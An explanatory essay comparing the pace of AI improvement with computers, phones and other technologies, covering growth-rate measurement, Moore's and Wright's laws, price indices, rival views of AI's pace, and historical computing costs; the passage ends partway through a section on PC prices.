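# How fast AI is changing compared with earlier computers, phones and other technologies

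## What it means to measure how fast a technology changes

People often say that an AI system is obsolete a year after its release. They mostly mean large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers release new versions every few months. Many see the short life of each version as a sign that technology is changing faster than ever. Engineers and economists have measured technological change since at least the 1930s, in fields including aircraft, chemicals, computer chips and solar panels, so we can compare this claim with earlier measurements.

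The word "obsolete" covers three kinds of change. Improvement is change in the technology itself, such as when a model answers harder questions or answers the same question for less money. Replacement happens when users leave one product for the next. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among people and organisations. Any of these can happen quickly while another does not. A carmaker that restyles its cars every year gets quick replacement with little improvement. Someone who uses a chatbot through a web page can switch to a new model in seconds and will do so for a small gain, whereas a factory owner keeps an old lathe until a new one is good enough to pay for itself. A system's working life, the time from its release until most of its users have left it, therefore depends on both how fast successors improve and how much better a successor must be before people switch. A short working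 life is not enough to show that a technology is improving rapidly, and neither a short working life nor rapid improvement shows how many people use it.

### Exponential growth and log points

The improvement rate of a technology is the yearly proportional change in its performance, or in its performance per unit of cost. Proportions matter because ten extra units of speed transform a machine that had ten and barely affect one that had a thousand. If the proportional change is the same every year, performance grows exponentially:

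Q(t) = Q₀ · e^(kt)

Here Q₀ is performance at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the improvement rate. Performance doubles every 0.69/k years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

The unit of k is the log point, a change of one in the natural logarithm of a quantity. Log points can be added across years, whereas percentages compound. Two years at 0.35 log points a year total 0.70, while two years of 41% annual growth total 99%. The two scales nearly agree at low growth rates and diverge at high ones.

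| Change in one year | Log points | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Performance rises 3% | 0.03 | 23 years |
| Performance rises 41% | 0.35 | 2 years |
| Performance doubles | 0.69 | 1 year |
| Price falls 52% | −0.73 | 11 months |
| Performance per dollar rises 13-fold | 2.56 | 3 months |

A fall of 0.73 log points is thus a little more than a halving.

Progress accelerates when the growth rate k rises, for instance when the doubling time shrinks from twelve months to six. A very high rate is not acceleration if it was just as high five years earlier. Steady exponential growth is easy to mistake for acceleration because the yearly gains keep growing. If performance starts at 1 and doubles every year, it gains 1 unit in the first year and 16 units in the fifth, but k stays at 0.69. On a logarithmic chart, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and acceleration bends the line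 upward. A person who notices that each year's AI models add more than the last year's did may therefore be seeing a constant rate.

Sometimes a technology's growth rate itself increases. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites long-term studies of computing that found faster-than-exponential growth, and suggests that a constant growth rate may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of fifty years or less.

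### S-curves

Many growth processes start out exponential and then level off, tracing a shape like a stretched letter S. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

S(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − h)))

M is the ceiling, h is the date at which the curve reaches half of it, and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. When the curve is at level S, its proportional growth rate is r · (1 − S/M). At a tenth of the ceiling, this rate is still 90% of r, so it is hard to tell an S-curve from an exponential using early data. At half the ceiling, the rate is half of r.

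Diffusion must eventually level off, because no more than 100% of people can adopt a technology. It is less clear whether performance does too. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) found 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, some decades long, in eleven series of performance data. The researchers judged the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests. By contrast, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) argues that the flattening earlier writers saw belonged to single firms, components or product generations, and disappears when one follows the best performance achieved across the whole field over decades.

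Much of this disagreement arises because researchers plot different measures. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) gives the clock speed of microprocessors as an example of a poorly chosen measure, since it stopped rising while other measures of the same chips kept improving. Computation per dollar, for instance, continued to rise. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models, can mislead in a similar way. The top score on a benchmark is 100%, so results must flatten as they approach it, even if the models keep improving.

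Improvement and diffusion are still linked. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, proposed that adoption of a new technology takes off at about the time its performance catches up with that of the technology it replaces. They tested the idea on music and video, comparing how much of each a dollar could deliver over the internet and on discs sent by post. Both cases supported the idea, but two cases are limited evidence. When a new technology catches up depends on the starting gap as well as on how fast each technology improves, so it can improve rapidly for years before many people have a reason to adopt it.

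Forecasts of how a technology will spread have wide margins of error. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves to the spread of solar power. They estimated with 90% probability that it will generate between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, a sixteenfold range.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was growing exponentially. In its usual form, Moore's law is that this number doubles about every two years. Researchers now use the name for the general hypothesis that each technology's performance follows the exponential formula above, with its own k. For costs, the exponent is negative.

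*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) describes how to estimate k. The researcher chooses a performance metric that reflects what buyers want from the technology, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and collects values of it over as many years as possible. The researcher then regresses the logarithm of performance on time, and the slope of the fitted line is k. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020), a later paper from the same group, kept only the record-breaking values so that a mediocre product released late does not lower the estimate.

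Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright, writing in 1936 about aircraft manufacture, related cost to the number of aircraft built so far:

C = C₀ · P^(−w)

C₀ is the cost of the first unit, P is cumulative production, and w measures how strongly cost responds to P. Every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same proportion, which is 20% if w is 0.32. Wright was thinking of workers and managers getting better at building one fixed design. Later researchers extended the law to whole industries whose designs change.

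The two laws often fit the same data equally well, even though time drives progress in Moore's law and production drives it in Wright's. If cumulative production grows by a steady r log points a year, Wright's law makes the cost fall by w · r log points a year, which is the steady decline that Moore's law describes. With w at 0.32 and production growing by 0.35 log points a year, cost falls by 0.11 log points a year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that cumulative production does tend to follow a fairly smooth exponential, so few historical cases can distinguish the two laws.

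The difference matters when explaining why a technology is improving quickly. If production causes the fall in cost, a boom in investment speeds up improvement and a slump slows it. Otherwise, the improvement would have come anyway. Lafond and colleagues note that causation can also run the other way, because a lower price raises demand and therefore production.

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) found some evidence that performance follows time more closely than effort. It compared 28 technological domains, each a set of products that serve one function using one body of knowledge. Performance tracked time well in all 28 (r² above 0.7), but it tracked the number of patents, used as a measure of inventive effort, very poorly in nine of them (r² below 0.5). Patent counts measure effort only roughly, however, and performance could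 still track spending or output well. In an earlier version of the study, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) concluded that Moore's law better describes long-run change across successive designs, and that Wright's law may be more relevant to a single design in a given factory.

### Price indices and quality

Both laws need a unit that stays the same over the years. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is nearly ideal, but a television bought today differs greatly from one bought in 1960, so a series of television prices understates the improvement. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge this flaw in their own data, which include television sets, and say that correcting every such series would have taken too much work.

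Economists deal with the problem by estimating a quality-adjusted price, the price of a fixed level of quality, followed while the products that supply it change. They have two main tools. A matched-model index follows the same products from one date to the next and averages their price changes:

change in index (log points) = average of ln(p₂ / p₁) over products on sale at both dates

Comparing each product only with itself prevents differences in quality from distorting the result, but it also leaves the quality of new products out of the calculation.

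A hedonic index uses regression to estimate how price depends on quality, and then tracks the price with quality held constant:

ln p = a + b · ln q + d(t) + error

In this equation, p is the price of a product, q is its quality (such as speed), b is the percentage by which price rises when quality rises 1%, and d(t) is a separate constant for each date. The change in d between two dates is the change in the quality-adjusted price, in log points.

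The results can be far apart. In an invented example, a company sells a small and a large computer and replaces both every January without changing its prices.

| Date | Small computer | Large computer |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | speed 1, $500 | speed 2, $1,000 |
| July, year 1 | speed 1, $500 | speed 2, $1,000 |
| January, year 2 | speed 2, $500 | speed 4, $1,000 |
| July, year 2 | speed 2, $500 | speed 4, $1,000 |

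In both year 1 and year 2, the two products on sale keep their prices from January to July, so the matched-model index does not change. No product is on sale in both July of year 1 and January of year 2. If a statistician links the new pair to the old index level, the index does not change between those dates either, and it ends at its starting level.

For the hedonic index, b equals 1 because a computer with twice the speed costs twice as much in each year. Average log price is the same in both years, but average log speed rises by 0.69, so d must fall by 0.69 log points, which is a halving of the price at a given speed. The table shows the same drop, with a computer of speed 2 costing $1,000 in year 1 and $500 in year 2.

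Real markets are seldom so extreme. Sellers often cut the price of an old model when a better one appears, and a matched-model index picks up those cuts. The hedonic method is only as good as its measure of quality. If buyers care about reliability but the regression includes only speed, the index will show gains that buyers do not experience. The choice between these methods matters a lot when comparing AI with earlier technologies, because a gap between two published rates may come from the index rather than the products.

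### Measured rates across technologies

Researchers can use a common formula to compare very different technologies. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) summarises the 28-domain study, which used 73 performance metrics, and gives improvement rates from 3% to 65% a year. These percentages are values of k, so 65% means 0.65 log points, or growth of 92% a year. At the slow end, the power an electric motor delivers per kilogram doubles about every 22 years, while at the fast end, optical telecommunications capacity per dollar doubles about every 13 months. Magee and colleagues caution that even the best-fitting exponentials are imperfect and are a starting point for more complex descriptions.

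The choice of metric and period can greatly change the measured rate. Triulzi and Magee estimate that genome sequencing improved by 0.29 log points a year, based on seven measurements of base pairs per dollar between 1970 and 2004. Farmer and Lafond, using a 13-year series of costs, estimate that the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 log points a year, nearly three times as fast. A comparison between AI and genome sequencing could therefore give very different results depending on the series used.

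Direct measurement needs decades of consistent data, which nobody has collected for most technologies. In 2015, Benson and Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for a substitute in patents. They found that technology domains improve faster when other inventors cite their patents heavily within three years of publication. Across the 28 domains they studied, the correlation between these early citations and the improvement rate was 0.76.

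Singh and colleagues extended the approach to almost the whole US patent system. They sorted about five million patents, granted between 1976 and mid-2015, into 1,757 domains by finding where two separate official classification systems overlap. For each patent they calculated its centrality, a measure of how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. They corrected this for the patent's age and field by comparing the real citation network with randomly rewired versions, which gave a score between 0 and 1. A regression on 30 technologies with measured rates then yielded the formula

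K = e^(6.22·X − 4.97) · c

where X is the average centrality of a domain's patents, K is the estimated improvement rate, and c is a statistical correction for working in logarithms. An increase of 0.1 in X multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9.

On these estimates, most technologies improve slowly. The mean rate is 19% a year, and more than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5%. Only 201 of the 1,757 domains exceed 36.5%, Singh and colleagues' rate for integrated circuits. The slowest domain is devices for removing hair and wrinkles, at 1.9%. The twenty fastest all involve software, and the fastest of these is computer network management, at 228.8%. The number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation, so large domains do not improve much faster than small ones.

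The evidence that the method works comes mainly from those 30 measured technologies, where an earlier version of the centrality measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate. That is strong for such an indirect indicator, but estimates for single technologies can still be far off, as a selection from Triulzi and Magee's data shows. Rates are in log points a year.

| Technology | Measured rate | Doubling time | Rate estimated from patents |
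|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | 0.65 | 1.1 years | 0.38 |
| Wireless telecommunications | 0.50 | 1.4 years | 0.43 |
| Integrated circuit processors | 0.36 | 1.9 years | 0.44 |
| Electronic computation | 0.33 | 2.1 years | 1.02 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.29 | 2.4 years | 0.12 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 7.3 years | 0.16 |
| Batteries | 0.07 | 9.9 years | 0.12 |
| Electric motors | 0.03 | 22 years | 0.08 |

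The patent method separates fast technologies from slow ones fairly well, but its estimate is three times the measured rate for electronic computation and less than half the measured rate for genome sequencing.

The figures for software deserve the most caution. None of the 30 measured technologies improves faster than 0.65 log points a year, so the estimate of 2.288 for network management is far outside the range the researchers used to fit their formula. Taken literally as an exponent, it means that the technology gets almost ten times better every year and more than eight billion times better in a decade. Singh and colleagues had to estimate the software rates because, as they point out, researchers have rarely if ever measured software performance over long periods. For the same reason, nobody can check the estimates. They do show that the overall spread of their rates resembles the spread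 of the measured rates in Farmer and Lafond's data. This checks the general pattern, but the high figures for particular software domains are still extrapolations.

### How well past rates predict later ones

If improvement rates changed at random, a measured rate would describe only the past. Farmer and Lafond used historical data to test whether past rates predict later costs. They gathered cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they picked a past year, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, projected it up to 20 years ahead, and compared the projection with actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts.

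Their model treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with a drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log cost changes by a constant μ, which is negative when the technology improves, plus a random shock n. The shocks accumulate. After a bad year the cost does not spring back to the old trend line but continues from wherever it has landed. For a forecast τ years ahead, made from m yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

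τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from future shocks, and more data does not reduce it. The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true trend, and it shrinks as the record lengthens. When the horizon τ is longer than the record m, uncertainty about the trend dominates. A ten-year forecast from four years of data has this problem, as can forecasts for any technology as young as the current generation of AI.

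Errors in the historical test grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what its simplest version allows, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a term for that tendency, which let them match the errors across nearly all horizons. Beyond eleven years, costs fell slightly less than forecast, though few series are long enough to test such horizons. Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to the longest tested, sixteen years, roughly as expected if each technology's rate stays constant. The data do contain breaks in trend, but they are not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

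One reservation is that Farmer and Lafond tested the method only on technologies that had improved over their whole record. They dropped 13 that had not improved significantly, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster who sees a technology improving does not yet know whether the improvement will last.

Even for technologies that do improve, forecast errors are large. The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year up to 2013. If that trend continued, the price in 2030 would be about 18% of its 2013 level, but one standard deviation in the model's forecast is a factor of about 2.8 in either direction, so an error of that size would not be unusual. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

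Technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. Across the sample, the typical size of the yearly shocks rises almost in proportion to the improvement rate (r² of 0.87). In a ten-year forecast, the model's standard deviation is a factor of about six for memory chips, whose costs fell by 0.45 log points a year, and a factor of two for solar modules. The expected fall in cost is also far larger for the chips, at about 90-fold, than for the modules, at less than threefold. A forecaster can therefore be more confident of a large fall in the price of memory than of any fall in the price of solar modules, even though the eventual price of memory is harder to predict.

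Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Wright's law with 51 products. The forecasts were only about as accurate as those from Moore's law, even though the researchers supplied the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. Their formula for the errors explains why the accuracy was similar. When production grows at a constant rate, the expected error is exactly the same under both laws. Wright's law can forecast more accurately only where production growth has varied a great deal.

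## Four views of how fast AI is changing

Forecasts based on past rates need long records, and the record for chatbots is short because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. People therefore also judge the pace of AI by comparing it with earlier technologies and by using theories of what drives progress. Some think AI is improving faster than any technology before it. Others see it as the latest in a series of computing platforms. A third view is that AI is improving quickly but its effects will take decades to arrive. A fourth is that the pace of progress is itself increasing.

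### Faster than any earlier technology

Mary Meeker is a venture capitalist known for her yearly slide reports on internet trends. In May 2025 she and her colleagues at the investment firm BOND published *Trends – Artificial Intelligence*, a 340-page report in which she calls the pace and scope of change "indeed unprecedented". The word "unprecedented" appears on 51 of those pages, according to *It's not your imagination*, a news article about the report.

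*10 Charts That Define the AI Boom, According to Mary Meeker* reports that Meeker believes AI is growing faster than personal computers, the desktop internet, the mobile internet and cloud computing did. The growth of ChatGPT outside the United States particularly impressed her. She bases her view on several trends that reinforce one another. AI companies started with the internet, smartphones and cloud computing already in place, so they could offer a new service to billions of people at once. Falling prices encourage developers to build on the models, their products attract users, and the prospect of more users attracts the investment that pays for better models.

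This argument combines how fast a technology improves with how fast it spreads. A service that reaches people through phones they already own can spread faster than the phone did, even if it improves more slowly. The report has separate evidence on improvement, including a slide that compares the falling price of AI with the prices of earlier technologies such as electricity. The slide counts years from a "year 0", which BOND defines as the first year with available data, and this may not be the year the technology was introduced. If improvement rates change as technologies mature, a price series that starts early in one technology's life is a poor match for one that starts late in another's.

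In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI makes a narrower claim. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is a quality-adjusted price, so the claim could be true even if few people used AI.

Epoch AI's researchers have also described how competition keeps AI improving. According to their *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A company therefore cannot rely for long on selling the same level of capability, because customers will soon be able to get it almost free. It has to build a better model or compete on something else, such as how well its product works with other software.

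Spending on AI is also growing very quickly. Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). This helps explain AI's rapid improvement, but raises doubt about how long that pace can last. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and three more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $2.5 trillion. If improvement depends on spending, as in Wright's law, it should slow when spending does.

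On this view, a year-old frontier model should lack abilities that new ones have, and a model that runs on a home computer should roughly match it. Programmers have reported such changes. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, published on the first anniversary of the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Willison (2026) argued that language models and the coding agents built on them had passed three significant turning points within a year. This is one experienced user's judgement, and it does not show that earlier technologies changed more slowly.

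### Another computing platform

Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, thinks much of this has happened before. He says a new platform reshapes the technology industry every 10 to 15 years. Personal computers followed mainframes, then came the web, smartphones and now generative AI. Each time, investment and new companies move to the new platform, and nobody knows at first which products will work.

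Early products therefore age quickly. Evans (2025) points out in his slides *AI eats the world* that the first company in PCs, web browsers, search engines, social networks and smartphones was not the eventual winner. His examples of early contenders include AOL and PointCast (which sent news to people's screens) on the internet, and Nokia and RIM (the maker of the BlackBerry) in mobile phones. He thinks people forget how many ideas failed and how unclear everything was, which would make the current confusion seem more unusual than it is. A later edition of the slides, Evans (2026), has the heading "This is totally different" followed by "just like the last time".

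Evans also says users abandon models so readily because the leading ones are very similar for most general purposes and have no network effects, meaning that a model does not become more useful to one person because others use it. A social network, by contrast, can keep its users after a better one appears because their friends are there. The leading companies build a new frontier model every six to nine months, so a year-old model is one or two generations behind.

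The comparison suggests that a year-old AI system should resemble a year-old personal computer or smartphone from the early days of those platforms. Better products will have overtaken it, and its maker may not last. As the platform matures, products should stay in use longer. The technology writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: Compaction is the New 640K*, compares today's AI systems with PCs running MS-DOS, the text-based operating system of the 1980s, and says they have barely begun a progression that took the PC 45 years.

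In an interview, Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, Evans called AI the biggest thing since the iPhone, but "only" that, and predicted that in ten years it would just be software. In slides from May 2025 (Evans, 2025), he gives databases as a precedent, because they seemed like superhuman memory in 1975 and are now ordinary programs.

Evans concedes that nobody knows how much better large language models could get, whereas with PCs, the web and smartphones, people knew the physical limits of what could happen in the next year. This weakens the analogy for forecasting improvement, which would be its most valuable use. The analogy also rests on only four earlier platforms and gives no rate of improvement.

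In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970, including electric light, running water, indoor toilets, cars, the telephone and antibiotics, changed American daily life more than computing or anything else has since. His earlier paper, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), cites a calculation that a housewife in North Carolina in 1885 walked 148 miles a year to carry 35 tons of water. Piped water ended that work, an improvement that could happen only once. Travel likewise went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and passengers today fly no faster.

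Gordon's 2012 paper includes a thought experiment in which a person chooses between two options. The first is to keep all the technology of 2002, including a laptop and running water, but have nothing invented later. The second is to have everything invented since, including smartphones and Facebook, but give up running water and indoor toilets. Gordon expects almost everyone to choose the first option.

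Gordon supports the argument with total factor productivity, the part of economic output that increases in labour and capital do not explain. After 1970 it grew at only about a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970. Critics reply that official statistics miss the value of free digital services. Gordon answers that the statistics also missed much of the value of the earlier inventions, including the fall in infant deaths.

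Gordon's book came out six years before ChatGPT, so its evidence concerns earlier computing. It shows that productivity can grow slowly even when technology improves rapidly and people replace it often. Americans replaced their computers and phones every few years throughout the period he describes as disappointing. By his argument, we can learn very little about how much AI has changed people's lives from the fact that a year-old model is out of date.

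### Fast invention and slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI methods are improving quickly but expect the effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and such technologies can still transform a society. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

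Their argument divides technological change into stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, illustrates them with computer programming:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | A code editor with AI |
| Early diffusion | The first users take up the products | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
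| Later diffusion | People and organisations adapt | Software becomes highly personalised |

Progress at one stage does not guarantee progress at the next. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and notes that tests of a model cannot be used to judge whether a product built on it is useful. The publisher Tim O'Reilly says, after an interview with Narayanan, that adoption sets the pace of change. Adoption depends on economic and social conditions, infrastructure and people's ability to adapt.

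Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who just replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. That required new buildings, new management and retrained workers, and factories took about 40 years to make good use of the technology.

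A second reason for delay is that mistakes can do serious harm. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested it at one hospital system and found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this case as an example of why organisations need time to test AI before they rely on it for serious decisions.

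On this view, a year-old model may be technically obsolete before most organisations have learned to use it. A newer model then makes little difference to them, because the old one was not what held them back. Individuals can lag too. OpenAI began offering reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Almost a year later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of free users had been using them on a given day.

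Critics think the comparison with factories fails. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that people were already using chatbots in fields such as medicine without waiting for their institutions to adopt them. They also expect AI to become capable enough to do much of the work of adapting. Factory owners had to rebuild for electric motors, but an AI system that could do everything a remote employee does would fit into an existing office. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, makes some of the same points with another year of evidence. It also suggests that the idea of AI as normal technology is popular mainly because people want it to be true, but that has no bearing on whether it is true.

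In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to common misunderstandings. They explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also distinguished deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight by changing the software behind a website, but diffusion requires those people to change what they do.

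The reply clarifies what they mean but does not settle who is right. A few years of data cannot test a prediction about decades, and both sides would expect an early period in which many people experiment but few organisations reorganise. The answer depends on whether future AI systems still need people to do the slow work of adapting.

### A rising pace

In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that people use the best tools of one period to create those of the next, so each round of progress goes faster. For example, engineers design computer chips with software that runs on the previous generation of chips. He also argued that success attracts more money and people, which raises the growth rate further.

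Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he argues that when one nears its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He calculated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He concluded that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the 2001 rate.

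He also applied the law to the whole history of life and technology. His charts show milestones such as the first cells, language, writing and the computer, with ever shorter gaps between them. The main objection is that people choose such milestones in hindsight. If a historian picks one important event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Progress appears to speed up tenfold at each step, but only because the historian looked at recent times in finer detail.

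The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that the same chart drawn in 1900 would have shown progress accelerating towards 1900. Kurzweil had tried to avoid bias by combining 15 lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias and museums. But nearly all their compilers looked back from about the same date, so they could share the same bias. The objection does not affect Kurzweil's figures for computing, which measure a defined quantity. Farmer and Lafond noted that other long-term studies of computing have also found growth faster than exponential.

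Another argument for acceleration is that better AI would speed up the research that produces better AI. This research consists largely of writing software, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI can do a growing share of that work. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of this feedback in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". The same feedback drives progress in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

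Feedback alone does not guarantee acceleration, because further discoveries may become harder to make. A simple model shows the condition:

k = c · A^(a − b)

Here k is the improvement rate, A is the current ability of AI systems and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how strongly better AI increases research effort, and b measures how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. If a is larger than b, k rises and progress accelerates. If they are equal, progress is exponential at a constant rate. If b is larger, progress slows even though better AI increases research effort.

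For instance, if a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, each doubling of ability raises the improvement rate by about 15%. If b is 0.7, each doubling lowers it by about 13%. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed similar opposing effects in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and judged that the feedback could well be strong enough to make progress accelerate. A shortage of chips for experiments could still limit that acceleration, since a faster researcher may spend longer waiting for results.

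If the pace is rising, the gap between year-old systems and the frontier should widen each year. If users also keep switching for the same size of improvement, systems' working lives should keep getting shorter. Working lives that are short but stable would fit steady exponential growth better.

### Where the views conflict

Many of these claims can be true together. AI could be getting cheaper faster than any earlier technology while its early products come and go as they did on other platforms and most organisations take decades to adapt. Evans largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on this last point. In his 2024 essay *The AI summer*, he gives cloud computing as his example of slow change, with only about a third of business computing tasks in the cloud after 25 years.

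Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says the dispute is over whether AI is normal. A person could reasonably think that AI's rate of improvement is not normal but that its spread is.

The views differ most about the future. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, experience with computers and phones will be a poor guide, and the human obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may matter less. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong artificial general intelligence arrived. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon, but they still disagree about how likely that is.

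Five factual questions divide the views:

- How does AI's improvement rate compare with the rates of earlier technologies? Meeker and Epoch AI need it to be higher, on measures that treat the technologies alike. Similar rates in the early years of PCs or phones would support Evans.
- How long do AI systems stay in use, and do people leave them because successors are much better or because switching is easy? If early PCs and phones had equally short lives, those of AI models are not a sign of a new trend.
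- Is the improvement rate itself rising? Kurzweil's law and the argument from AI research both require this, whereas Epoch's claim about prices would hold even at a constant rate.
- How quickly do people and organisations change what they do because of AI? Sign-ups are weak evidence on this. The time that new technologies take to reach most American households has also been falling for about a century, as Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* describes, so fast adoption could continue an old trend.
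- How much can we learn from people's impressions? Users can notice abilities that benchmarks miss. But they may also forget how quickly earlier products aged, or take a single impressive release for a change in the overall pace.

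## How quickly personal computers and mobile phones improved and aged

Computers are the obvious comparison for AI because they improved rapidly for decades, their owners replaced them every few years, and economists followed their prices closely. The record for smartphones is shorter, but it covers their change from a new product that people replaced quickly to a mature one that they keep for years.

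### The cost of computing since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates how the cost of computation changed between 1850 and 2006. To compare manual arithmetic with PCs, Nordhaus counted how many standard computations each could do in a second. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

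No single test suits every machine, so Nordhaus used several and linked them into one series. He measured the earliest calculators by how long they took to add, and computers up to about 1975 by formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and other features. He measured later computers with suites of test programs, whose tasks include chess, image recognition and modelling fluid flow. To check the links, a colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a modern PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test, and 410 billion times by the linked series.

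The cost of a computation, after inflation, fell by a factor of about seven trillion in all, but progress before the 1940s was slow. This cost includes the price of the machine, spread over its life, and the cost of running it. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

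| Period | Fall in cost (log points a year) | Fall in cost (% a year) | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.01 | 1% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | 46% | 14 months |

Using a statistical test, Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to 1944, although the years around it fit almost as well. Around that time, engineers moved from mechanical calculators to machines built from relays and vacuum tubes, and began to store programs in memory. Estimates of earlier machines' speed are rough and can differ by a factor of three. But spread over 95 years, an error that large would change the rate of improvement by only about 0.01 log points a year, too little to have produced the break.

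The rate of progress in computing fell by half between the first decade after 1945 and the fourth, then more than tripled. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, which began in the 1960s on another of his measures. The jump after 1985 is far too large to be a statistical accident, but the small drop after 1995 could be one. Electronic computers were already 40 years old when progress accelerated, so a technology's improvement rate does not have to decline steadily as it ages.

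Nordhaus called the gains in computing since 1945 far larger than those for any other good or service on record. He compared the price of computing power, which fell by 47% a year relative to wages in the six decades after World War II, with that of electricity, which fell by 6% a year in the half-century after its introduction.

Nordhaus's series measures only calculation, but people buy whole computers. In late 2005, an $809 Dell PC contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the price covered the disk, case, software and other parts. Those parts were probably not getting cheaper as fast as processors, which is one reason price indices for whole PCs fall more slowly than his series. But computers also gained abilities that no earlier machine had at any price, and his series captures little of that improvement.

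### Prices of personal computers

Economists who study PC prices mostly use hedonic indices, which adjust for quality and often show much faster falls than simpler methods. In *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990's*, Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 30% a year between 1989 and 1992. Over the same years, the simple average of PC prices fell by 11% a year, and a matched-model index, which leaves out the quality of new models, fell by 19% a year.

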